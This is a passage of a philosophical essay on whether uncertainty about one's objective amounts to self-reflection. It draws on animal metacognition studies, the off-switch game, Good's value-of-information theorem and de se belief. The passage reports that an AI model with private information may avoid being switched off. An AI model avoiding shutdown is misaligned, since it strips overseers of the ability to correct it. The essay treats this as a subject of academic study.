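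Each participant did 60 trials of an implicit task and then 60 of an explicit one. In the implicit task, they picked the longer of two lines or the patch with more dots, and won 10p if they were right or lost 10p if they were wrong. They could also click an arrow to skip the trial without winning or losing anything. Nicholson and colleagues scored how much harder the skipped trials were than the attempted ones. The explicit task had no arrow. Participants chose, and then answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?" If they answered "yes", they won 10p for a right choice and lost 10p for a wrong one. If they answered "no", they won and lost nothing. Nicholson and colleagues scored this task with gamma, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

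In both groups, the skipped trials were harder than the attempted ones, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose which to skip. On the explicit task, the autistic group's gamma was significantly lower, by 0.67 standard deviations. The correlation between the two scores, 0.12, was not significant. Performance on two tests of reading other people's minds accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in gamma but less than 1 per cent of the variation in skipping. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, a later study by much the same team (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues), also found lower explicit accuracy in autistic children and adolescents, and again no significant difference on the implicit task.

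The group difference on the explicit task is better evidence than the low correlation. The autistic adults skipped about four of the 60 implicit trials (6 per cent), and the others skipped about eight (13 per cent). They had little reason to skip more, because a blind guess would win or lose 10p and so was worth nothing on average, the same as choosing the arrow to skip. A score that depends on so few trials is noisy, and noise makes correlations smaller. With 43 people, a correlation of 0.12 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. Nicholson and colleagues conclude only that opting out does not necessarily test for metacognition in animals. They do not claim that macaques lack metacognition, or that macaques do without it in this task.

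The results also fit the rival view that there are two separate kinds of metacognition, one implicit and one explicit, and that only the explicit kind draws on mindreading. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that this view might be right but see little to motivate it. Several of their opponents hold a version of it.

### Replies to the first-order reading

Couchman and colleagues' second argument turns Carruthers's own theory against him. Carruthers had explained why an animal holds back from a close choice by proposing a gatekeeping mechanism. When two conflicting plans are nearly equal in strength, the mechanism stops the animal from acting on the slightly stronger one and makes it gather information. Couchman and colleagues reply that this mechanism takes the outputs of first-order cognition, assesses them, and changes the animal's strategy. They argue that this is a second-order process,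 so in their view Carruthers has already accepted that one is involved, though he doesn't call it that.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a process is metacognitive just because it operates above the processes it regulates. The gatekeeper acts on the strengths of two plans, but nothing in its description requires it to represent either plan as a mental state. A desk robot's gatekeeper could be a rule to wait if its two best options are within 0.1 of each other. The robot would be metacognitive by Couchman and colleagues' standard, but Carruthers would say it isn't, because it only compares two numbers about the desk.

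Proust agrees with Carruthers that monkeys do not represent their mental states as mental states, but she thinks they still have a kind of metacognition, which she calls procedural metacognition. While an agent tries to remember or perceive something, the activity itself supplies cues, such as how quickly an answer starts to form. Through experience the agent learns which cues tend to precede success. The cues give rise to feelings of certainty or doubt, which guide the agent's decisions. The information comes from how the processing is going rather than from the content of what the agent is perceiving or remembering.

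Some of Proust's evidence comes from children. In one study, children of three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, then tried to match each animal to its object. Their spoken confidence was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong, but after correct answers they looked longer at the high-confidence faces on a rating scale. This resembles the dissociation in the autism study, but Proust takes it as a sign that there are two kinds of metacognition, whereas Carruthers and Williams distinguish metacognition from ordinary decision-making.

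She also cites an experiment in which rats identified the main component of a mixture of smells, then waited several seconds for a reward or gave up and restarted the trial. Even with the same mixture, their willingness to wait differed between right and wrong choices. The activity of about 20 per cent of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice had been right, and it tracked accuracy rather than expected reward. Proust concludes that the rats' confidence did not come from learning what each smell was worth.

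This is good evidence against a simple explanation based on rewarded stimuli, but weaker evidence against one based on a first-order posterior. A rat's sense of smell is noisy, so the same mixture produces a slightly different signal each time. If that signal determines both choice and confidence, as in Fleming and Daw's first-order model, confidence will tend to be lower when the choice is wrong. Like the desk robot, the rat could have a probability that is only about the smell, even though it varies from trial to trial.

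The desk robot fails even Proust's definition, which is more liberal than Carruthers's. Its 0.8 comes from the draft in the bin and a model of how the woman behaves, and the robot gets no feedback from how the calculation went. A robot would come closer if it learned that it is usually wrong about desks when its calculation takes a long time to settle, and held back in those cases. It might still fall short. Carruthers objects that if control and monitoring were enough for metacognition, the systems that guide our movements would have it too. Proust answers that those systems work automatically, whereas metacognition produces conscious feelings that the agent can act on or ignore.

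Langland-Hassan finds her answer incomplete. He takes up a challenge from the psychologist Josef Perner, who pointed out that an animal might decline because it judges the *trial* to be difficult. Such a judgement depends on the animal's abilities, but "this room is hot" depends on the speaker's body in the same way, and nobody calls that a thought about oneself. The robot's equivalent would be judging that this desk is a hard case. Langland-Hassan thinks judgements of difficulty still matter, because an agent that also has the concept of uncertainty can go from "this question is very difficult" to "I do not know the answer". What the monkey does would then be one component of human self-knowledge, though the monkey would lack the concept of uncertainty.

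Shea, Boldt and colleagues, in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, propose a more precise test, which distinguishes information about a cognitive process from a representation of it. If the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line, the variance across the group carries information about how reliable the estimate is, because it indicates how far the neurons agree. The variance merely correlates with reliability until the brain uses it to decide how much weight to give the estimate. It then becomes a metacognitive representation. Shea and colleagues call this system 1 metacognition and think that many animals have it. System 2 metacognition, which is probably unique to humans, makes such representations available for reasoning and for telling others "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". They suggest that its function is to help people coordinate, for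 example by giving more weight to the more confident of two observers.

By this test, the desk robot has metacognitive information but no metacognitive representation. The variance of its posterior, a measure of its uncertainty, is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.16 when p is 0.8. Anyone who knows p can calculate this variance, but the robot doesn't, and it chooses among the three options using only p. A robot that estimated how noisy its own camera was, and relied on the camera less when the noise was high, would have system 1 metacognition, but about its camera rather than its objective. Even calling this metacognition is open to dispute, since the study of people's sense of control over their actions, described earlier, treats giving less weight to a noisy cue as first-order.

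Carruthers and Williams later moved somewhat closer to their opponents' view. By 2022 they distinguished model-based metacognition, which requires at least a simplified model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, in which an agent represents one of its mental states or processes without such a model. They still denied that opting out is evidence of the model-based kind, but they accepted two examples of the model-free kind in animals. One is curiosity and the signal that accompanies a failed memory search, which they think involve a representation with the content *unknown*. The other is a signal that represents how heavily the animal's mental resources are engaged, which the animal uses to decide how much effort to make.

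The concession does not help the desk robot, which has no signal for *unknown* or for effort. It has one probability for each hypothesis, and a probability of 0.5 is not a third hypothesis meaning "unknown". But the concession does narrow the gap. If an engineer added a signal that switched on when no hypothesis was above 0.75, and other routines could respond to it, the robot would have a candidate for model-free metacognition without any model of itself.

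### Machines that decline

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the opt-out task to deep reinforcement-learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards, and to vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The systems had to tell two stimuli apart, with rewards for right answers and punishments for wrong ones, and they could choose not to answer. The researchers measured how the rate of not answering changed with the similarity of the stimuli, and found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitor their own uncertainty when making risky decisions.

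Even a strong result would have been open to Carruthers's reading. An agent that learns from rewards will start declining hard trials if declining has brought more reward on similar trials, and this requires only an estimate of each option's value. The experiment can show that uncertainty affects what these systems do, but that is already true of the desk robot by design. The experiment also concerns uncertainty about a stimulus, not about what the system should pursue.

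Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, distinguish the ability to assess one's own decisions from the ability to regulate decisions spontaneously according to uncertainty and risk. For the first, they propose meta-d′, a measure of how well a subject's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. For the second, they use signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions based on noisy evidence. They applied both to GPT-5 and two other language models. This distinction matters because, as the desk robot shows, a system can regulate its decisions by a probability without assessing anything about itself.

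### "Probably" and "my credence"

Let θ be 1 if the woman wants her desk cleared and 0 if she wants it left alone. The robot at 0.8 might be in either or both of two states, which we could express as follows:

- θ is probably 1.
- My credence that θ is 1 is 0.8.

A credence is a degree of belief. The two sentences express different beliefs. The first expresses a belief about the woman, held with a certain strength. The second expresses a belief about the robot, which the robot could hold with complete certainty while remaining unsure about her. In ordinary speech, though, the sentences are nearly interchangeable, and someone who says "I'm fairly sure she wants it cleared" is usually talking about the woman.

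Different evidence bears on each. If she takes the draft back out of the bin, that is evidence against the first, but not evidence that the robot was wrong about its own credence, which really was 0.8 before she did it. If an engineer found that a faulty memory chip had changed the stored figure to 0.6, that would be evidence against the second, but it would not be evidence about what she wants.

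The researcher behind the glass can share the robot's first belief exactly, but not its second. When she says "my credence is 0.8", she is talking about herself, so to agree with the robot she would have to say "the robot's credence is 0.8".

Every calculation that the desk robot makes uses the first kind of state. The robot does not need a record of its earlier probabilities, so it may have no way to represent, or notice, that its credence has risen from 0.5 this morning to 0.8 now.

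A programmer could add a line of code that displays "My credence that θ is 1 is 0.8" whenever someone asks. The robot would then do well on a version of Nicholson and colleagues' explicit task, since it could answer "yes" to "Are you confident?" whenever p was above 0.75 or below 0.25. But if no other part of the robot used that figure as information about the robot, the code would add a report without changing how the robot reasons, and the robot would still differ from a person who has noticed that she is unsure.

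## Does deciding to ask require the agent to reason about its own beliefs?

The desk robot can decline a job using only its current probability that the woman wants her desk cleared. Deciding to ask her first seems to require more. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does, so a robot that decides to ask appears to anticipate a change in its own beliefs. If so, reward uncertainty brings a form of self-reflection whenever there is something to learn. This is the best technical argument that uncertainty about one's own objective counts as self-reflection, and the mathematics of asking is explicit enough that we can check the argument step by step.

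### Act, switch off or wait

In the off-switch game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait for the human's decision. The main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that she is rational, which here means that she lets the action go ahead if its utility to her, U, is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise. The robot does not know U, so it compares expected values:

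- acting is worth E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0) + E[U | U < 0]·P(U < 0);
- switching off is worth 0;
- waiting is worth E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), because she stops the action whenever U is negative.

Waiting beats acting by the harm she would prevent, and it beats switching off by the benefit the robot would otherwise give up. The gain over the better of those two alternatives is whichever amount is smaller:

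Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0)}.

Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If it assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is better than any other choice.

Suppose clearing the desk is worth +10 to the woman if she wants it cleared and −20 if she wants it left alone. If the probability that she wants it cleared is 0.8, acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. Switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The formula gives a gain of min{8, 4} = 4.

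The payoffs in this calculation are what clearing the desk would be worth to her, and the rule that she stops harmful actions is an assumption about how she behaves. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are the robot's degrees of belief, but the robot uses them as weights, as in any expected value calculation, and does not need the premise "my credence is 0.8". The last step compares three numbers. The robot never has to consider what it will believe after she answers.

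The robot can decide to ask without reasoning about its own beliefs because it will have nothing left to decide afterward. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that deferring differs from learning something before making a decision: a robot that defers cannot hear her say no and then clear the desk anyway. Waiting would still be worth 8 if an engineer wired her button directly to the robot's motors and wiped its memory while it waited.

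Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also put the robot's reasoning into words: if the human doesn't switch me off, the action must be good for her, and if she does, it must be bad, so it is good that I won't get to do it. The "me" here refers to the machine she may switch off, not to its beliefs. Elsewhere they write that an agent should treat being switched off as an observation "that its utility estimate is incorrect". That does describe a belief, but the proof requires only the simpler conclusion that the action would be bad for the human.

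They also show that when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, the gain from waiting rises with the spread of the curve. In the desk example, however, the gain is min{10p, 20(1 − p)}, where p is the probability that she wants the desk cleared. The gain is largest, about 6.7, at p = 2/3, where clearing the desk and doing nothing are equally good. At p = 1/2, where the robot is least sure of her wishes, the gain is only 5. This suggests that the robot does not defer by measuring its own uncertainty. Its reason to wait depends on the harm and benefit at stake under each hypothesis, and can be small even when the robot is very unsure.

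A confident robot still has some reason to ask. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice has a 90% chance of wanting the hotel and its average value in those cases is 45. The gain of 0.5 easily disappears if Alice sometimes answers wrongly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* that an AI with private information may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational.

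### Looking before choosing

A robot that gathers evidence and then decides for itself is a better candidate for reasoning about its beliefs. The central result is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Under the theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well on average if it looks at evidence before choosing, provided that looking doesn't itself reduce its utility. It does strictly better if the evidence might change its choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

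Suppose the desk robot can look into a recycling box in the corridor before it decides. The probability of finding another old draft there is 0.8 if the woman wants her desk cleared and 0.2 if she wants it left alone. For each combination of finding and action, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the finding and the payoff of the action under that hypothesis, then adds the results. For clearing the desk after finding a draft, the sum is 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.2 × (−20) = 5.6.

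| | Clear the desk | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Draft in the box | 5.6 | 0 |
| No draft in the box | −1.6 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 0 |

A robot that decides without looking has to pick one column, and the better column is worth 4. A robot that looks first can pick the better entry in each row, clearing the desk if it finds a draft and leaving it alone if it doesn't. That is worth 5.6 + 0, so looking adds 1.6. The best entries from every row can never total less than a single column, which is all that Good's theorem requires.

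Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the general proof in the same way. It starts with the agent's posterior probabilities after each possible result and multiplies them by the probability of that result. The product equals the prior times the likelihood, by Bayes' rule, so the calculation no longer needs the posteriors. The robot can therefore calculate that looking is worth 1.6 without calculating what it would believe afterwards.

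However, Skyrms points out an assumption that is about the agent itself. The agent must be certain that after seeing the evidence it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act that is best according to its new probabilities. He imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put into his brain a worm that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes.

A desk robot with this fault would leave the desk alone after finding a draft and clear it after finding none, which is worth −1.6. If the fault has probability q, looking is worth 5.6(1 − q) − 1.6q = 5.6 − 7.2q. When q is above about 0.22, that is less than the 4 the robot can get without looking, so it should refuse free evidence. A robot that reasons this way has a belief about how its own beliefs will respond to evidence.

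Neth thinks that sufficiently advanced agents will plausibly give some probability to failing to update by Bayes' rule, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and an agent is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. He adds that for any probability of failure, however small, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility requires the agent to reject information.

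The ordinary desk robot has no q. Its figure of 5.6 is correct only if it will update properly, but it can rely on updating properly without representing that it will. Similarly, someone who plans in the evening to catch an early train relies on remembering the plan in the morning, but she doesn't need to think about her memory.

Suppose that, given a draft in the box, the probability that the woman wants her desk cleared is 0.94. The robot can value the evidence using this claim about the woman and the evidence, without also predicting its own belief ("If I find a draft, my credence will be 0.94"). The two figures agree as long as the robot updates correctly, so it needs the prediction about itself only if it allows that they might differ.

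### Planning over possible posteriors

When an agent has a series of decisions to make, a planner often works with posteriors directly. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought such methods from operations research into AI. In belief-space planning, each state the planner considers is a possible posterior of the agent. With two hypotheses, a posterior is a single number p, so the states are the numbers from 0 to 1. If the robot looks in the box, p moves from 0.8 to about 0.94 with probability 0.68 and to 0.5 with probability 0.32.

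The value of a posterior b is

V(b) = max over a of [r(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′)],

where a is an action, r is its expected immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, the sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the posterior that the agent would reach after taking a and observing o. In the desk example, the robot can earn about 8.2 from 0.94 by clearing the desk, and nothing from 0.5. The average is again 5.6, but this time the robot has got there by considering its own possible posteriors.

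*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of planning as thought about one's own beliefs. The paper is about active inference, a theory that explains perception and action in terms of Bayesian beliefs. It calls an agent sophisticated to the degree that it has "beliefs about beliefs". When choosing an action, a sophisticated agent considers what it would believe afterward, whereas an unsophisticated one considers what would happen. By this account, reinforcement learners that plan in belief space are also sophisticated to some degree.

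One example is a gambling machine with three arms. Either the left or the right arm pays out, and the other loses money. The player doesn't know which is which and can't switch after pulling either one. The middle arm pays nothing but shows which arm wins. An unsophisticated agent pulls the middle arm because it reduces uncertainty. A sophisticated agent works out how each possible answer would change its beliefs and what it would do next, then pulls the middle arm because that leads to a safe win.

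Friston and colleagues give the clearest published statement of the view that planning to learn involves beliefs about one's own beliefs. Their description would fit an assistance-game robot that plans in belief space, although they are not writing about uncertain objectives.

But the same plan can be stated without mentioning beliefs. The player will pull whichever arm the machine reveals. The desk robot's plan can be "clear the desk if there is a draft in the box" instead of "clear the desk if p reaches 0.94". Boutilier and Poole explain in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* that planning with belief states produces optimal policies without explicitly considering past history. The posterior summarizes what the agent has observed, and a planner could use the observations themselves, though less efficiently.

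This translation works only if the agent can describe the evidence. Skyrms considers an observation whose result the agent has no words for, and reports a solution by Paul Graves. The agent treats its own final probabilities as unknown quantities and trusts them, meaning that if it supposes it will end up giving some claim a probability of 0.94, then under that supposition it gives the claim 0.94 now. Good's theorem still holds. Here the agent does think about its future beliefs, because it has no other way to distinguish the possible results. The desk robot would be in this position if it judged desks with a neural network that output only a probability. Even then, it could treat that output like a thermometer reading, although the network is part of the robot.

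The translation also fails if the agent cares about its beliefs for their own sake. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, study decision problems in which utility can depend on the agent's belief as well as the state of the world. A desk robot with a bonus for a sharper posterior over θ would have improving its own information as one of its goals. An assistance game has no such bonus, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the robot has a reason to learn even though learning is not one of its objectives.

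### Working out the policy in advance

A sceptic can go further and remove the posteriors from the robot altogether. A designer could solve the planning problem before switching the robot on and install only the answer:

1. Look in the recycling box.
2. If there is a draft in it, clear the desk.
3. If there is no draft, leave the desk alone.

This robot looks first exactly when the planner would, and it earns the same 5.6 on average. It has no estimate of how likely she is to want her desk cleared, so it has no such belief to reason about.

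Kaelbling and colleagues show that one can sometimes extract such a controller, with finite memory, from the solution to a POMDP. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) search directly for the best controller of a limited size, without using the optimal Bayesian solution as a reference. The search scores each controller by its average reward under a prior, but no one has to calculate a posterior. Seeing a robot ask at the right moments therefore doesn't show that it reasons about its beliefs, or even that it represents probabilities.

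Someone who thinks that asking requires reflection could reply that the robot with three instructions never decides to ask and only carries out its designer's decision. This is a fair point. The sceptic has shown that behaviour alone cannot establish that an agent thinks about its beliefs, but has not shown that agents which plan for themselves have no such thoughts. Whether they do depends on what their internal states represent.

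Compiling a policy in advance also has practical limits. Meuleau and colleagues report that their method's running time increases quickly with the size of the controller, so it suits problems where a fairly simple policy is nearly optimal. A designer could not write out an answer for every history in an environment as large as the one in *AssistanceZero*. A network that has learned from experience when to ask is an intermediate case, since training has replaced the designer's calculation. We could learn whether it tracks anything like a posterior only by examining the network.

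Some agents would keep information about themselves even in compiled form. Suppose the desk robot had to learn its fault rate q from its own record of mistakes. A designer could compile the optimal policy into a controller, but the controller's memory would have to distinguish a robot that has often misread the evidence from one that seldom has. Even without probabilities, as in the sceptic's reply, that memory would still track a fact about the robot. The ordinary assistance game involves no such fact, because only θ is hidden.

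### Questions put to the world

People often describe asking in terms of knowledge. A woman who opens a drawer to look for her keys will say that she didn't know where they were and wanted to find out. She is explaining her action by a belief about her own ignorance and a desire to end it. Some psychologists give the same kind of explanation when monkeys look for hidden food before choosing a container.

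Carruthers thinks this is a mistake about people as well as monkeys. On his account, which Carruthers and Williams summarise, curiosity is a motivating feeling whose content is a question, such as *where the food is*. The question is about the food. A hungry bird searches its memory for one of its food stores and finds nothing. This failure triggers the question, which keeps the bird searching until it forms a belief that answers it. The process responds to the bird's ignorance, but on this account the bird does not represent that ignorance.

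Carruthers and Williams point to behaviour in creatures that few researchers credit with metacognition. Ten-month-old babies who have seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall will bang it on a surface. If they have seen it apparently hang in the air, they drop it repeatedly. They seem to be testing whether it is solid or can float. Pigeons and monkeys will give up part of a food reward to learn a few seconds early whether the food is coming.

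The evidence from pigeons also shows that curiosity is different from the value of information in Good's sense. Early news about the food does not help the pigeon get more of it, so a desk robot that valued evidence only for its effect on her payoff would never give up anything for such news. The pigeon behaves more like an agent with a bonus for being informed. If Carruthers is right, even a creature that wants information for its own sake need not think about its own beliefs.

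Capuchins fail at tasks in which they should look before choosing, while macaques succeed. One possible explanation is that looking requires metacognition and capuchins lack it. Carruthers and Williams instead attribute the difference to cognitive style, since capuchins tend to try everything quickly. They propose a test in which people search for information while also judging their own confidence. If searching relies on metacognition, the confidence task should interfere with it more than an equally hard task of another kind. They predict that the two tasks will interfere equally, though they later allowed that curiosity involves a signal meaning *unknown*.

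Carruthers and Williams do not discuss assistance games, but if their account were applied to the desk robot, the content of the robot's search would be *whether the woman wants her desk cleared*. Both this question and her answer are about the woman.

### Choosing what to compute

The desk robot could also improve its decision by spending longer analysing a picture it has already taken. An ideal Bayesian agent would gain nothing from this, because it has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports. A real machine has limited time, so it has to decide whether more thinking is worth the delay.

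Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed rational metareasoning, a theory of such choices, around 1990. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes the theory's central quantity, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberation.

Suppose the robot's fast routine has identified a sheet of paper in the bin as a draft and put p at 0.8. A slower routine could examine the picture again. The robot estimates a 0.3 probability that the slower routine will lower p to 0.5, where clearing the desk is worth −5, and expects it to raise p slightly otherwise. If p fell to 0.5, the robot would leave the desk alone and avoid a loss of 5, so running the slower routine gains 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average. If the delay loses 0.5, the net gain is 1, and the robot should run the routine.

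The arithmetic is much the same as for looking in the recycling box, but the unknown is now the result of the robot's own slower routine rather than a fact about the corridor. A researcher behind the glass with a faster computer might already know what the picture contains, and would then have no reason to run the routine. To value the computation, the robot has to estimate how its own thinking would change its probability. This requires it to predict something about itself, which a robot that only values outside evidence doesn't have to do.

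The sceptic's reply about compiled policies applies here too. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues for training language models to reason only for as long as is worthwhile for a given problem. During training, the reward for a chain of reasoning is the increase it produces in the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to its length. The trained models write shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. The training procedure calculates both the increase and the penalty, so the model need not calculate either when it answers. It may simply have learned to write long chains for certain kinds of problem.

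A system that makes these choices while it runs is a stronger case. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built one at Meta, described in *Thinking Before Thinking*. Its controller assigns work to other model calls, known as workers. In each cycle, the controller updates a written account of what the run has established, proposes further computations, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends out the one it chooses. For example, while working on a proof, it might record that one lemma is still unverified and have a worker check it instead of restarting the proof.

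On ProgramBench, which tests whether an agent can reconstruct a program, the system scored 71.5 per cent with GPT-5.5. An agent with the same workers but no separate control stages scored 63.7 per cent. The two systems also differed in their use of memory and in how much history they carried forward, so the comparison does not show that the written self-assessment produced the gain. Dahal and colleagues also found that the extra deliberation can hurt performance when the budget is small.

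"The lemma may be false" is a thought about mathematics, but "no worker has checked the lemma, and 20 calls remain" is about the state of the system's own work. By this standard, the controller reasons at least partly about itself, even though it treats its task as given and its design includes no uncertainty about the objective.

An assistance robot with limited computing time could apply the same method to θ by estimating whether working out what the woman wants for another minute would be worth the wait. It would then be reasoning about its own inference about its objective, which requires a model of how that inference behaves. The assistance game does not provide such a model because it ignores the computing time needed to calculate the posterior.

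## What must an agent represent to have a model of itself?

A robot deciding whether another minute of thinking is worth the delay needs some model of how its own inference behaves. An agent with such a model is not necessarily reflecting on itself, because it can hold accurate information about itself without realising that the information is about itself. In that case, the information may be of no use to it.

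### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter. Eventually Perry realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and although this belief was true and about him, it had led him to keep following the trail.

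Perry then imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees the messy shopper in a mirror, doesn't recognise himself, and says truly, "He is making a mess." His belief is now about a particular man, who is in fact Perry, but it would make him speed up rather than stop. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not stop him either, unless he also believed "I am John Perry," which again uses the word "I". Philosophers call such "I" beliefs *de se*, or first-person, beliefs.

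The desk robot could be in the same position. Suppose the company keeps a table of its robots, and one row reads "unit 7: camera faulty". The desk robot is unit 7, and it has read the table. Unless something connects that row with the images the robot receives, it will keep trusting its camera.

David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) offers a general account of such beliefs, on which to believe anything is to ascribe a property to oneself. A man who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Either everyone in his world has that property or no one does. Other properties, such as being in aisle five of a library, belong to some inhabitants of a world and not to others, and Lewis calls beliefs that ascribe these irreducibly *de se*. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on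 the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and there is no further fact about the world from which he could learn it.

Perry and Lewis were not writing about reward learning, but their accounts are easy to apply to it. On Lewis's account, the robot's belief about θ is about the robot only in a very thin sense, because the robot ascribes to itself the property of living in a world where the woman wants her desk cleared. The woman and the researcher behind the glass also have that property. The belief about θ is therefore not irreducibly *de se*, but the belief "my credence that θ is 1 is 0.8" is.

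Uncertainty about one's objective can be irreducibly *de se*. Suppose a company delivers two identical robots to two identical offices. Robot A is to serve a woman who wants her desk cleared, and robot B is to serve her colleague, who wants his left alone. Each robot knows what both people want and which robot serves whom, but it doesn't know which robot it is, so it doesn't know its own objective. If clearing is worth 10 where it is welcome and −20 where it isn't, a robot that gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 expects −5 from clearing and does nothing. Seeing a casing marked "A" in a mirror will help only if the robot recognises the casing as its own.

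The ordinary assistance game leaves no room for this kind of uncertainty. It has one robot, and its rules fix whose wishes count.

### Whether action needs an "I"

Some philosophers deny that first-person thought has a special role in action. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever set out to show that the topic is an illusion. María de Ponte, in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, calls Perry's reply to them devastating. Ruth Millikan raised a narrower objection in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), arguing that an agent does not generally need to take account of the relation between a word like "I" and what it refers to in order to act. Prosser, in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, defends the more common view with a regress argument and concludes that first-person states are essential for common kinds of action, and perhaps for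 all action.

The desk robot gives Millikan some support. Its wiring sends its commands to its own wheels, so it can clear desks without any symbol for itself. But when it receives information about itself under a description, such as "unit 7" or "robot A", something must link that description to the machine that is about to move.

Adding a row called "self" to the company's table would not be enough. Richard Holton, in *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015), stresses that for Lewis, ascribing a property to oneself is a basic relation, not a matter of picking out an object, the self, and describing it as one might describe somebody else. How the robot uses the row would matter. If the entry "camera faulty" makes the robot give less weight to the images it is now receiving, the robot is using the entry as information about itself, whatever the label.

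### Learning one's own ability

Several researchers have proposed formal models of agents that represent themselves, and the proposals differ in what their probabilities range over. The one closest to reward learning is in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), which describes AI agents that compete for jobs. Each agent has a type, also written θ, that represents its abilities and affects how much its work is worth. The agent is uncertain of its type but can pay for internal experiments that produce signals about it. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting posterior the agent's "self-esteem". Its reputation is the posterior that others can form from its public record.

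Suppose the desk robot is either skilled, and tidies a desk properly with probability 0.9, or clumsy, and does so with probability 0.3. It starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The robot gains 10 for a properly tidied desk and loses 6 in effort on every job, so accepting a job is worth 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0. It first tries a practice desk. If it succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is skilled to 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. Its chance of success on the real desk is then also 0.75, and the job is worth 1.5. If it fails, the job is worth −2.25 and it should refuse. The robot has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on the practice desk, so the practice attempt is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 to it.

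This is the same kind of calculation as the one about looking into the recycling box. Yet Zhang and colleagues call it metacognition, which they define as an agent's ability to learn about and adapt its own capabilities. The term fits that definition because the type belongs to the agent, not to a client. The agent can also change its type by training, whereas a robot in an assistance game cannot change what the human wants. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents will need such abilities to compete, but they do not test this claim in the paper.

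Metacognition in this sense may not require an agent to represent its own beliefs or reasoning. The robot could learn its own success rate the same way it would learn a new vacuum cleaner's.

### Inferring an internal state

An agent might instead infer a state it is in at the moment. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, built agents that search for food in a grid of 7 × 7 squares and infer whether they are in "pain". Each agent first calculates a "happiness" score, which can combine the food reward, a comparison with what the agent expected, and a comparison with a level it aspires to. A score below zero counts as a noxious signal and any other score as harmless. A hidden Markov model, which estimates a changing hidden state from noisy signals, turns these into a probability of pain. The agent subtracts a multiple of that probability from its happiness score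 and learns from the result:

well-being = happiness − w · P(pain | signals so far).

In the "normal" version, an agent that is certain it is not in pain assigns probability 0.2 to being in pain at the next step. A noxious signal has probability 0.8 if the agent is in pain and 0.1 if it isn't, so one such signal raises the probability of pain from 0.2 to 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67.

Petrowski and Gašić searched for the best settings for each design and ran it 300 times. In one test, the food changed corners every 1,250 steps. Among agents whose happiness depended only on food, the best one without pain averaged 1,587 of its 5,000 steps at the food, while the best one with normal pain averaged 3,102. A "chronic pain" version averaged 4,143. When the food stayed put, pain helped in most designs, but not in the two that relied on comparison with an aspiration level, alone or together with the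 food reward.

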